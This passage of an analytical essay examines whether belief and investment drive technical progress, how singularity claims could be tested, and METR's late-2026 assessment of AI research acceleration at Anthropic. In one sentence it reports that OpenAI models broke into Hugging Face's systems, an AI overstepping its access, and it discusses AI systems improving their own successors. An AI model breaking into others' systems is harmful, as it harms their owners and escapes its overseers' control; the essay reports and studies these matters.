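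MacKenzie regards a steady technical trend as an institution, which lasts because people expect it to last and plan accordingly. Economists have sometimes described such a trend as a "natural trajectory", as if it continued by its own momentum, but he argues that no trend does.

His best example is the supercomputer industry. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers expected speeds to rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 therefore decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. He learned that new chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The expectation also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers would pay more than $20 million.

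### How Moore's law became a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes how he turned this observation, now known as Moore's Law, into a business tool. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies developed the materials and manufacturing equipment it needed. According to the paper, Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry, then set up national and international roadmaps that gave everyone a common direction and pace.

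A roadmap helps because a new generation of chips needs new machines and materials at the same time. A supplier has no customers if it finishes early and may lose them if it finishes late. A shared date lets all the suppliers invest at once, and the chip arrives on time partly because they expected it to. Mollick (2006) describes the same feedback loop, in which companies turn predictions based on Moore's law into production goals, and meeting those goals seems to confirm the law.

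Belief in Moore's Law did not make every version of it come true. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017), Moore reviewed the trend in 1975 and slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The law survived partly because he changed it to match what engineers could do. Chips with 30 billion transistors still fitted the revised forecast in 2017. If the number had doubled every year since 1975, those chips would have had about two million times as many transistors.

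Keeping to the slower pace still took a growing effort. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7% a year. Factories also became expensive. MacKenzie estimated that a leading chip plant cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, when the world had around twenty of them. Belief in the law helped companies justify this spending, although they were already less certain that the trend would last. Nordmann adds that people in the industry never denied that physical limits would eventually end the trend.

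As the parts of a chip approached the size of atoms, the trend became much more expensive to sustain but slowed only a little. The transistor count rose from 30 billion in 2017 to the 114 billion that Thorstad gives for 2022, doubling every 2.6 years on average. Two chips are too few to establish a slowdown, but the energy efficiency of graphics chips had also been doubling only every 2.7 years. Intel's managers knew the target as well as anyone, but that was not enough to keep the company dominant in the industry after the mid-2010s.

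### The investment loop in AI

A similar loop now connects expectations about AI with the money that companies spend on it. In *AI's Scale* (2026), MacKenzie traces this loop to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, recognised images with 40% fewer errors than its best conventional rival. Researchers concluded that earlier neural networks had fallen short mainly because they were too small. Sam Altman has said that when OpenAI started in 2015, its founders had a "like, religious, level of belief" that the networks would keep getting better as they grew.

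The loop has five steps:

1. **Expectation.** Investors and managers come to believe that larger AI systems will be more capable.
2. **Capital.** They pay for data centres. In 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on them between 2025 and 2028, and Citigroup forecast $7.8 trillion of AI investment in all between 2025 and 2030.
3. **Hardware.** The money buys chips and power stations. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s.
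4. **Capability.** The larger models perform better. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that their models predicted the next word of a text more accurately as size, data and computing increased.
5. **Stronger expectation.** The results seem to justify another round. In February 2025, Altman wrote that companies could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains.

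The evidence is strongest for the link from hardware to capability, because researchers have measured it over a wide range of model sizes. The link from capability back to expectation is less predictable. A small gain may attract a lot of money if investors think the company with the best model will take most of the market, while a large gain may disappoint people who expected more.

This loop can speed up AI progress even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. It depends on investors supplying more money in every round, so it isn't self-sustaining acceleration. Rising AI ability could come from this loop, from AI improving AI, or from both. The two can also strengthen each other, since signs that AI is speeding up research give investors another reason to invest.

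Loss of belief can also reinforce itself, as in a bank run. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with a model that needed far fewer resources, which briefly threatened to end the boom. MacKenzie thinks that fear of missing out usually keeps a bubble growing until an event, perhaps a small one, suddenly ends it.

### Claims made around a share sale

In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), a Romanian report, compares two versions of its filing. On 2 November, the company warned that it might be nearing a threshold in its safety policy, at which AI progresses about twice as fast as a reference pace. On 10 November, it said people should treat the threshold as already reached. Playtech notes that the change did not necessarily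 reflect a new discovery, and that nobody had shown that Anthropic's AI could improve itself without people.

A week later, two days before trading was due to start, the writer Eryk Salvaggio published *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which criticised the growing confidence in the idea. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic had commissioned the research organisation METR to assess its progress, then withheld the evidence METR found most useful on the grounds that competitors might copy its methods. He mentions in the same passage that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Mentioning the two together invites readers to consider the company's incentive to exaggerate in order to sell shares, though he does not accuse it of doing so.

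Most of his argument is technical. Much of the recent improvement has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Benchmarks tend to use the same kinds of tasks, so high scores do not show that AI is getting better at the parts of research that a computer cannot check. He also argues that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, but a loop of improvement needs variety.

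Salvaggio supports this with an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to judge the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed. This is good evidence that those agents could not yet replace human researchers, but weaker evidence about later systems. Even an AI that does only the engineering could speed up research considerably.

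The share sale gives outsiders a reason to trust the company's claims less, but not to think them false. The same documents also contained a letter in which Anthropic's founders told investors that safety might require slower progress, a warning unlikely to raise the share price. Even an exaggerated claim could speed up AI, though, by helping the company raise money for chips. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, selling new shares worth 5% of the company would raise about $70 billion.

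### When belief slows progress

Belief in rapid progress can also lead people to slow it down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. Its co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* notes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop, but says Anthropic's leaders seem sincere.

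Others were more critical of the proposal. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, who called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" ahead of the share sale and thought the company did not plan to pause. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that Anthropic warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway.

A company gives up little by calling for a slowdown, so a pause is better evidence that it believes its own warnings. OpenAI did pause some of its training later in 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The pause shows that fear can interrupt progress, but it followed an actual incident, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened in response to a forecast alone.

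The effect of a pause depends on whether it is repeated. Suppose AI's ability doubles every four months and progress stops completely during a pause. If every company stopped once for two weeks, each later milestone would arrive two weeks late, but the doubling time would still be four months. If they all stopped for one month in every four, the doubling time would rise to about five and a third months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because new chips would keep arriving and researchers would keep thinking.

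A company that pauses alone may only lose its lead. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how managers who disliked mechanisation adopted it because they assumed their competitors would. Likewise, people who thought more accurate nuclear missiles were dangerous did little to oppose them because the missiles seemed inevitable. If AI companies think the same way, each may continue only because it expects the others to, even if all would prefer to slow down.

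A successful warning also makes the original forecast harder to judge. MacKenzie notes that people who respect a technology's dangers may keep it safe, while confidence in its safety can cause accidents. If companies slowed down because they feared an intelligence explosion, and no explosion followed, sceptics could say the fear had been groundless. Testing that claim would require estimating what would have happened without the slowdown.

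### Limits that money cannot remove

Money and belief can bring a technology to its limit sooner without moving the limit. Airliners stopped getting faster, even though many people in the 1960s expected the gains of previous decades to continue. In the logistic example with a ceiling of 1,000, the technology took 13.8 years to get halfway. If extra investment doubled the growth constant, it would get there in 6.9 years and still level off at 1,000.

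Some limits apply to only one method of building AI, however, and investors can fund research on another, which is a reason to be careful about the limits of the present method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the supply of human-made training data has peaked because there is only one internet. Companies hope AI can produce new data, but nobody knows how well this will work. MacKenzie reports that much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and that a language model trained on all the text does worse than one trained on a careful selection of it.

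Money can also run out before a technical limit matters. Altman has written that an AI model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it, so each equal gain requires multiplying the resources again. Suppose that training a leading model costs $1 billion, that the computing it needs grows fourfold a year, and that each dollar buys 40% more computing every year. The cost would nearly triple annually, reaching about $190 billion after five years and $1.6 trillion after seven. That is more than the average of $1.3 trillion a year that Citigroup forecasts for all AI investment. Even if belief in rapid progress grew stronger, investors could not cover such costs for long, though more efficient software could postpone the problem.

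### Separating belief from technology

One way to estimate the effect of belief is to calculate how fast a technology would have improved if spending had stayed the same. Figures from Bloom and colleagues allow a rough estimate for chips. The table uses Jones's equation to calculate progress with research effort held at its 1971 level until 2014, assuming that the number of transistors was doubling every two years in 1971. The third row sets λ at 0.5 instead of 1 to allow for duplicated work.

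| Research effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Doublings | Doubling time in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose 18-fold, as it did | 3 million-fold | 21.5 | 2 years |
| Constant, no duplication | 1,100-fold | 10 | 8 years |
| Constant, with duplication | 10,000-fold | 13 | 5 years |

On these assumptions, chips would still have gone through about half to three-fifths of their doublings if research had not increased. The rest depended on the extra research, but belief in Moore's law was only one reason for it. Companies also spent more because they were selling more chips. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the roadmap's shared timetable, so it is a better measure of the effect of extra research than of the effect of belief.

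A researcher could compare AI models trained with the same amount of computing in different years, so that any improvement would have to come from better methods or data rather than larger training runs. Investors would still influence the result, because they also pay for the scientists and experiments that produce better methods. A fair comparison would also have to hold the number of scientists and experiments constant, which is difficult while both are growing along with computing.

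The causes would be easier to tell apart if investment fell. If spending on chips and staff stopped growing but AI progress kept accelerating, the investment loop could not explain the acceleration, and AI's own contribution to research would be the most likely cause. If progress slowed along with spending, much of the earlier speed probably came from the money.

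## What observations could decide the question

A fall in investment would help show what drives AI progress only if researchers could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The two look much alike over a few years, and whether progress appears to accelerate can also depend on the scale researchers use to measure it.

### How long the curves stay close together

In the earlier worked example, a technology starts at a level of 1 and initially grows at 50% a year, compounded continuously. The table compares growth under three values of the returns exponent, r, with logistic growth towards a ceiling of 1,000.

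| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.1 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 | 7.34 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 20.1 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

After two years, the curve with r = 1.1, which becomes infinite in year 20, is only 6% above the exponential, and the curve with r = 0.9 is 5% below it. Even after four years, the logistic curve is less than 1% below the exponential.

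Errors in real measurements can easily be larger than these gaps. The 1960 population formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. Ord calls current measurements of machine intelligence "quite rough and noisy", and expects it to be extremely hard to tell where AI is heading if its growth is anywhere near the border between two kinds of curve.

In practice, observers also have to estimate the growth constant, which makes the task harder. Suppose someone has three readings from the r = 1.1 curve, taken at the start, after one year and after two. An exponential drawn through the first and last readings grows at 53% a year and misses the middle one by 1.4%. If each reading could be wrong by 20%, the mismatch in the middle would stay below that error until the record was about six and a half years long. By then the technology would have grown 50-fold, and a third of the time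 to the singularity would have passed.

Taking more measurements helps with independent errors, because they partly cancel, but not with errors that all the measurements share, such as scores inflated by companies training AI on tasks that resemble the tests.

Ceilings are also hard to detect early. A logistic curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is below the matching exponential by roughly the same percentage. Measurements accurate to 10% therefore can't reveal a ceiling until the technology is about a tenth of the way there, with just over three doublings left.

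Measuring growth over a wide range of A gives a much more precise estimate of r. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), so when r is 1.1, the rate rises by a factor of only 1.07 each time A doubles. Suppose measurement error leaves the ratio between an early and a late growth rate uncertain by a factor of 1.2 either way. If A has doubled between the two measurements, r could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.36. If A has grown 1,000-fold, the range narrows to between 1.07 and 1.13.

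### Why r above 1 does not prove that infinity is coming

Even a precise value of r applies only to the levels the technology has already passed, while Ord's blow-up condition depends on all the levels above them.

Suppose a technology follows the r = 1.1 curve until it reaches a level of 1,000, after about ten years. Its percentage growth rate then stops rising, perhaps because the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter. From then on it grows exponentially at about 100% a year and never becomes infinite. A second technology follows the r = 0.9 curve to the same level, which takes about 20 years, and then switches to an r of 1.1. It becomes infinite about 60 years after the start. Extrapolating from measurements below 1,000 would give the wrong outcome for both technologies.

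Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and r below 1 as limited evidence against it. This evidence is more useful for the runaway claim than for the infinity claim, because the runaway claim concerns a finite range. If r has stayed above 1 while AI improved 1,000-fold, it may well stay there for another tenfold improvement, but that is little reason to expect r to stay above 1 at every higher level.

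Changes in r are also informative. If r fell from 1.4 over one tenfold improvement to 1.2 over the next and 1.05 over a third, the acceleration would probably end soon. Ord also recommends tracking the generation time, which could reveal a coming limit before the growth curve does. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it, especially for a model's initial training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers.

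A test based only on r could miss a dangerous change. Ord describes a case in which AI makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, so a decade's worth of progress at the old pace happens every year. If progress was already exponential, r stays at 1 and only the growth constant rises. To detect this, observers would need to look for a jump in the growth rate as well as steady acceleration.

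A curve that fits the data accurately also doesn't establish what caused it. Bellina and colleagues model several histories by assuming that new things come from combining existing ones. For population, they count pairs of people, and the number of people follows a hyperbola. For milestones in the history of life and technology, they allow combinations of any size, and the number of milestones per year follows a hyperbola. They criticise earlier researchers for attributing both curves to the same process because they look alike.

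A third result is that the number of US patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, with no sign of a singularity. Each patent combines technological codes, or labels for the technologies it uses, and many more combinations become possible as codes are added. Bellina and colleagues explain the absence of a singularity by the slow growth in the number of codes, which was linear until about 1980. To find the cause of a curve for AI, researchers would likewise need separate records of its inputs, such as hardware, staff and the amount of research that AI does.

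### How the scale changes the curve

The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs and their odds of winning. The choice of scale can also determine whether the measured exponent is above or below 1. On the r = 1.1 curve, an observer who records A itself finds an exponent above 1 from the first day. An observer who records the natural logarithm of A finds an exponent that starts near zero and passes 1 only after 12.6 of the 20 years to the singularity, when A has grown 22,000-fold. Until then, the second observer would find diminishing returns.

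Both observers would still see their measure become infinite in year 20, because the logarithm of a quantity grows without limit whenever the quantity does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, and he proves that similar measures agree on whether a singularity occurs. They may disagree on whether growth is faster than exponential, which is the question that a few years of data can help answer.

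Other measures are not similar in this sense, and one can become infinite while the other approaches an ordinary number. This could happen to METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability. It is the length of the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The time horizon could become infinite if a model made mistakes at random, any mistake ruined the task, and engineers reduced the error rate by two mistakes per 100 hours of work each year.

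| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | 50% time horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 34.7 |
| 4.9 | 0.2 | 347 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The time horizon follows a perfect hyperbola, with a singularity after five years, but the number of mistakes falls in a straight line to zero. The infinity comes from the choice of measure, just as the mean time between failures becomes infinite when the number of failures reaches zero.

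An infinite time horizon would be a remarkable achievement, but Ord says it would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests. The model might still be unable to keep learning from experience, learn from a few examples or think creatively. Other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing. He therefore thinks that time horizons are probably the wrong tool for detecting growth towards a singularity. (METR's present tasks take people up to 16 hours, so in practice the tests could not measure such a long horizon anyway.)

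Ord gives a similar warning about computing efficiency. An AI system's efficiency could become infinite while it remained worse than people at some tasks, because even unlimited computing might not help with work whose quality nobody can check automatically.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can avoid choosing a scale for intelligence by looking at the economy instead. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus argued that faster computers do not by themselves make an economy grow faster, because electronic output cannot replace food, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs.

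The elasticity of substitution measures how readily companies replace labour with information when information becomes less expensive. If it is 1.25 and the price of information halves relative to that of labour, companies use about 2.4 times as much information per worker. Their spending on information then rises relative to spending on labour, and a growing share of the economy benefits from rapid improvement. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 1.7 times as much, and information's share of spending falls. Nordhaus concluded that if the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

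Nordhaus's model combines labour with "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar assets. When the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and its growth rate rises without limit. Nordhaus simulated a case with a constant workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers' share of total income shrank towards zero.

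For practical purposes, Nordhaus defined a singularity as an economy that grows by more than 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes 80%. Output grows double-exponentially in the late stages of the model, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

He began with consumer demand. If people spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, the average growth rate would rise. He compared prices and spending for 89 categories of goods and services in the United States between 1929 and 2012 and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift toward them would not have implied unlimited growth, because the average could rise only to the growth rate of the fastest sector.

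The other six tests concern production.

| Measure | Expected near a singularity | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | About 1, possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Weakly positive |
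| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information's share of capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly | Weakly positive |
| Productivity outside the IT industries | Rising, if official figures miss improvements in IT | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The elasticity matters most in the model, but the data on it are the least clear. Studies of information capital alone suggest a value above 1, though the value for equipment such as computers may have been below 1 since 2000.

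Productivity gives the clearest negative result. A rise would have been less conclusive, because other inventions can also raise productivity. Labour productivity has the same weakness as the time horizon. Nordhaus points out that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing the last pilot with a drone makes it infinite.

Capital's rising share of income fits the model, but some economists attribute much of the rise to housing or to errors in the figures. Nordhaus extended the trend and found that capital's share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years. Capital did not rise relative to output, because information capital was still too small a part of the total. Information's share of capital grew mainly through intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen. At the long-term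 rate, information would take more than a century to make up 80% of capital.

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus agreed that the statistics understate some gains, such as improvements in mobile phones. But if businesses were receiving much better technology than the figures showed, industries that use it should have appeared unexpectedly productive, and most did not.

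Nordhaus concluded that "the Singularity is not near" because four tests were negative or ambiguous and the other two put it about a century away. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), was published under the same title in an economics journal. A forum discussion of it, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two more tests. If a singularity were approaching, the price of capital goods should fall quickly and wage growth should accelerate, but prices outside computing were falling slowly and wage growth was slowing.

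These results are good evidence that no economic explosion had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about when one might begin. Extending the trend in capital's share in a straight line assumes that the trend will not accelerate, but whether it will is what the test is supposed to find out. With an elasticity of 1.25, raising the share from 40% to 80% requires effective capital per worker to grow almost 7,800-fold. That takes 73 years at 13% a year, but only 22 years at 50%. The date therefore depends on how fast AI improves in future, which past national accounts cannot show.

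The elasticity also may not need to be above 1. Nordhaus derived that requirement for a fixed division between labour and information capital. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, progress can accelerate with an elasticity of 0.61, because AI keeps learning tasks that only people could do before. A low elasticity would rule out an explosion only if AI stopped learning such tasks or learned them too slowly.

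National statistics may also lag. A feedback loop inside a few AI companies could run for some time before it affected the productivity of hospitals, farms and building firms. Nordhaus expected the economy to "flash warning signals" long before workers lost their place in it. That expectation is reasonable for the slow process he simulated, but a rapid explosion in software might leave little time between the first signal and the event.

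The commenters on the forum disagreed about how much weight to give the tests. One considered them evidence against an early singularity and thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was probably below 50%, but criticised Nordhaus for relying on strong assumptions and a small amount of short-term data. The same commenter thought Roodman's projected median date of 2047 was probably at least 20 to 40 years too early, because periods of slow growth tend to persist and Roodman's model doesn't account for this. Another saw no reason to trust Nordhaus's model more than Roodman's, since Roodman handles chance more carefully and Nordhaus makes more assumptions about how the economy works.

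Nordhaus's data end before the AI boom of the 2020s, so applying the tests to today's AI requires new figures. Capital's share of income is a useful measure to follow, and his projection implies that it will rise by 4.7 percentage points every decade. A much faster rise that housing could not explain would be a reason to abandon his conclusion.

### Claims that can fail

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "AI will one day improve itself explosively" is not falsifiable, because after any year of ordinary progress a believer can say that the day has not yet come. A falsifiable version needs a measure and a date. Specifying a mechanism also helps, because it leaves fewer excuses if the forecast fails and shows which part of the reasoning to examine.

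Nordhaus made a small forecast of this kind. He wrote that the fastest supercomputer, which performed 93 × 10^15 operations a second in 2016, would reach 10^18 by 2017 if speeds kept growing by 82% a year. At that rate it would have taken until 2020, and the first machine in the official ranking to pass the mark, Frontier, did so in 2022. The failure is informative because it shows that speed grew by only about 50% a year. The failed population forecast of 1960 was also useful, because demographers could identify the falling birth rates that had ended the trend.

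A forecast's date is less useful when it is far away. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, describes an economy with a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which technology offers such high returns that only the world's wealth limits it. He thought historical trends pointed to a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half. His forecast has a mechanism, a measurable outcome and a rough date, but nobody making decisions today can wait until about 2150 to check it. Forecasts like this could be tested sooner if they also included predictions for each decade before the final date.

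Even a precise date may not settle the question. The hyperbola that Bellina and colleagues describe for Kurzweil's milestones becomes infinite in 2029, so the curve will be wrong if 2029 passes normally. But a second version of the model, in which events arrive in separate steps, continues past 2029 without ever becoming infinite. A supporter could switch to that version and keep the theory. Bellina and colleagues prefer the stepped version and advise against using the date as a forecast.

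The predicted event can also be too vague to test. Bellina and colleagues report that some writers interpret a singularity in the data as a sign that growth must slow down, while others expect a great transition. They quote Koppl and colleagues, who say that a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether." No outcome could contradict a forecast that allows for all of these.

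Forecasts expressed as probabilities are harder to refute outright, but they can still lose support. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion in the next 25 years, equally likely in any year, and a 50% chance to none at all. After ten years without one, the probability should fall to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%

The 0.3 is the probability originally assigned to the remaining 15 years. People who give no dates can't make this calculation, so they can stay as confident as they were at the start.

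### What could refute the prediction claim

The claim that people cannot foresee events beyond the singularity is unusually hard to test because it can mean different things. It is implausible that nobody could predict anything, since even the most intelligent machines presumably could not send signals faster than light. A weaker version, that nobody could predict every detail, is already true today. A useful test has to address a claim between these two, such as that forecasts of politics, jobs and technology would be much less reliable after superhuman AI than before it.

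The most direct test would be to write such forecasts down now, agree on what would mark the arrival of superhuman AI, and check the forecasts several years after it arrives. If they came true about as often as similar forecasts had before, the claim would be false. The test cannot produce a result before superhuman AI arrives, and if its arrival went badly, people might not survive to check the forecasts.

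Forecasters can already test a weaker claim, that prediction becomes less reliable as AI improves. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. If skilled forecasters' average score on questions about technology rose from 0.15 towards 0.25 while their score on unrelated subjects stayed the same, that would support the claim. The questions would have to be equally difficult each year, which is hard to ensure.

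Such a test should also separate unpredictability from speed. If technology changes ten times as fast, a forecast for one year ahead covers as much change as a ten-year forecast did before, so it will probably be less accurate. That lower accuracy alone would not mean that the future had become harder to understand. It would be fairer to compare forecasts that cover the same amount of technical change. If these stayed equally accurate, people would need to update their plans more often, but their models would still work.

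### Evidence for and against each claim

In the table, the cultural claim is the weaker one, that culture shapes the expectation of a singularity.

| Claim | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence | Would do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity: some technological quantity passes every finite value by a definite date | New physics that allows unlimited computation, and rounds of improvement that keep shrinking towards zero | A minimum length for a round that no improvement can avoid | A time horizon that becomes infinite because the model stops making mistakes |
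| Runaway: AI improves AI to a level far above human ability | Growth that keeps speeding up over a wide range of ability while spending, staff and hardware stay constant | AI does most of the research, but progress does not speed up | A company head announces that the singularity has begun |
| Prediction: people cannot foresee events beyond a certain point | Forecasts covering the same amount of technical change get worse as AI improves | Forecasts made before superhuman AI prove as accurate afterwards as earlier ones did | A single surprising event, or a single successful forecast |
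| Cultural: the expectation comes from shared stories and communities | Groups with the same data keep different forecasts, and believers stay confident after their reasons fail | Forecasts from different communities converge as new measurements arrive | A resemblance between the forecasts and religious prophecy |

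## What measurements of AI progress show in late 2026

The strongest support for the runaway claim would be AI progress that keeps speeding up while spending, staff and hardware stay constant. Outsiders can't easily check for this, because AI companies keep their newest models and most of their research records private. In autumn 2026 METR examined one company, Anthropic, from the inside and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

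### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November 2026, after an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), by the commentator thezvi, reprints METR's list of the data it saw. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and software efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code teams produced and the cost of running Anthropic's own AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

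The main result uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Anthropic's version, the AECI, also covers unreleased models. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

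METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Three unreleased models are an important part of the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their codenames are Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the last of them finished training in September or October.

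METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's use of it was already growing every year before October 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of these can explain why it has lasted so long. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast.

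The 80% figure applies only to the present. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the acceleration may have begun before AI became its main cause. Employees told METR that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes contributions on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no sign that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is weaker than evidence that no bottleneck exists, because METR changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as Anthropic provided more detail.

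### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, readers have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80% figure and the bottlenecks. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but thought they were the right decision. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

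The AECI result is easier to examine, and it depends heavily on how researchers analyse the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different treatments of the benchmarks. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts slowly and then adopts its rivals' methods will accelerate even if the field does not.

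A single jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose scores usually rise by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds an extra 8 points at once. Scores then rise by 23 points that year, and a straight line through the first and last scores is about one and a half times as steep as before. dprkay suspects that something like this happened when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. In dprkay's view, METR's data rule out a jump alone but fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. On this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than METR estimates.

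Most of the AECI evidence comes from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and good scores on such tasks do not always mean useful work. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. AECI may also underestimate progress. METR says that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects, and that some of the growth rates it examined had recently risen further.

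The employees' own estimates are much higher than one would expect from the test scores. Those using the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both figures come from interviews and informal polls, and the company's measured progress had only doubled. People may overrate the help they get, and much of research is waiting for experiments, which faster coding does not shorten.

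Self-reported gains can also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found median self-reported gains of threefold in speed but only 1.4- to twofold in the value of their work. That month, METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in an earlier risk report, in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR is therefore right to treat the new self-reports only as consistent with a doubled pace.

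Kwa (2026) tried to estimate AI's effect on research output from the amount of code instead of from opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Even if research output rises only as the cube root of the amount of code, that increase would double it. Kwa argues that every standard economic model he tried gives a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. His argument assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written before AI, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

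### The threshold and the reactions

In August Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

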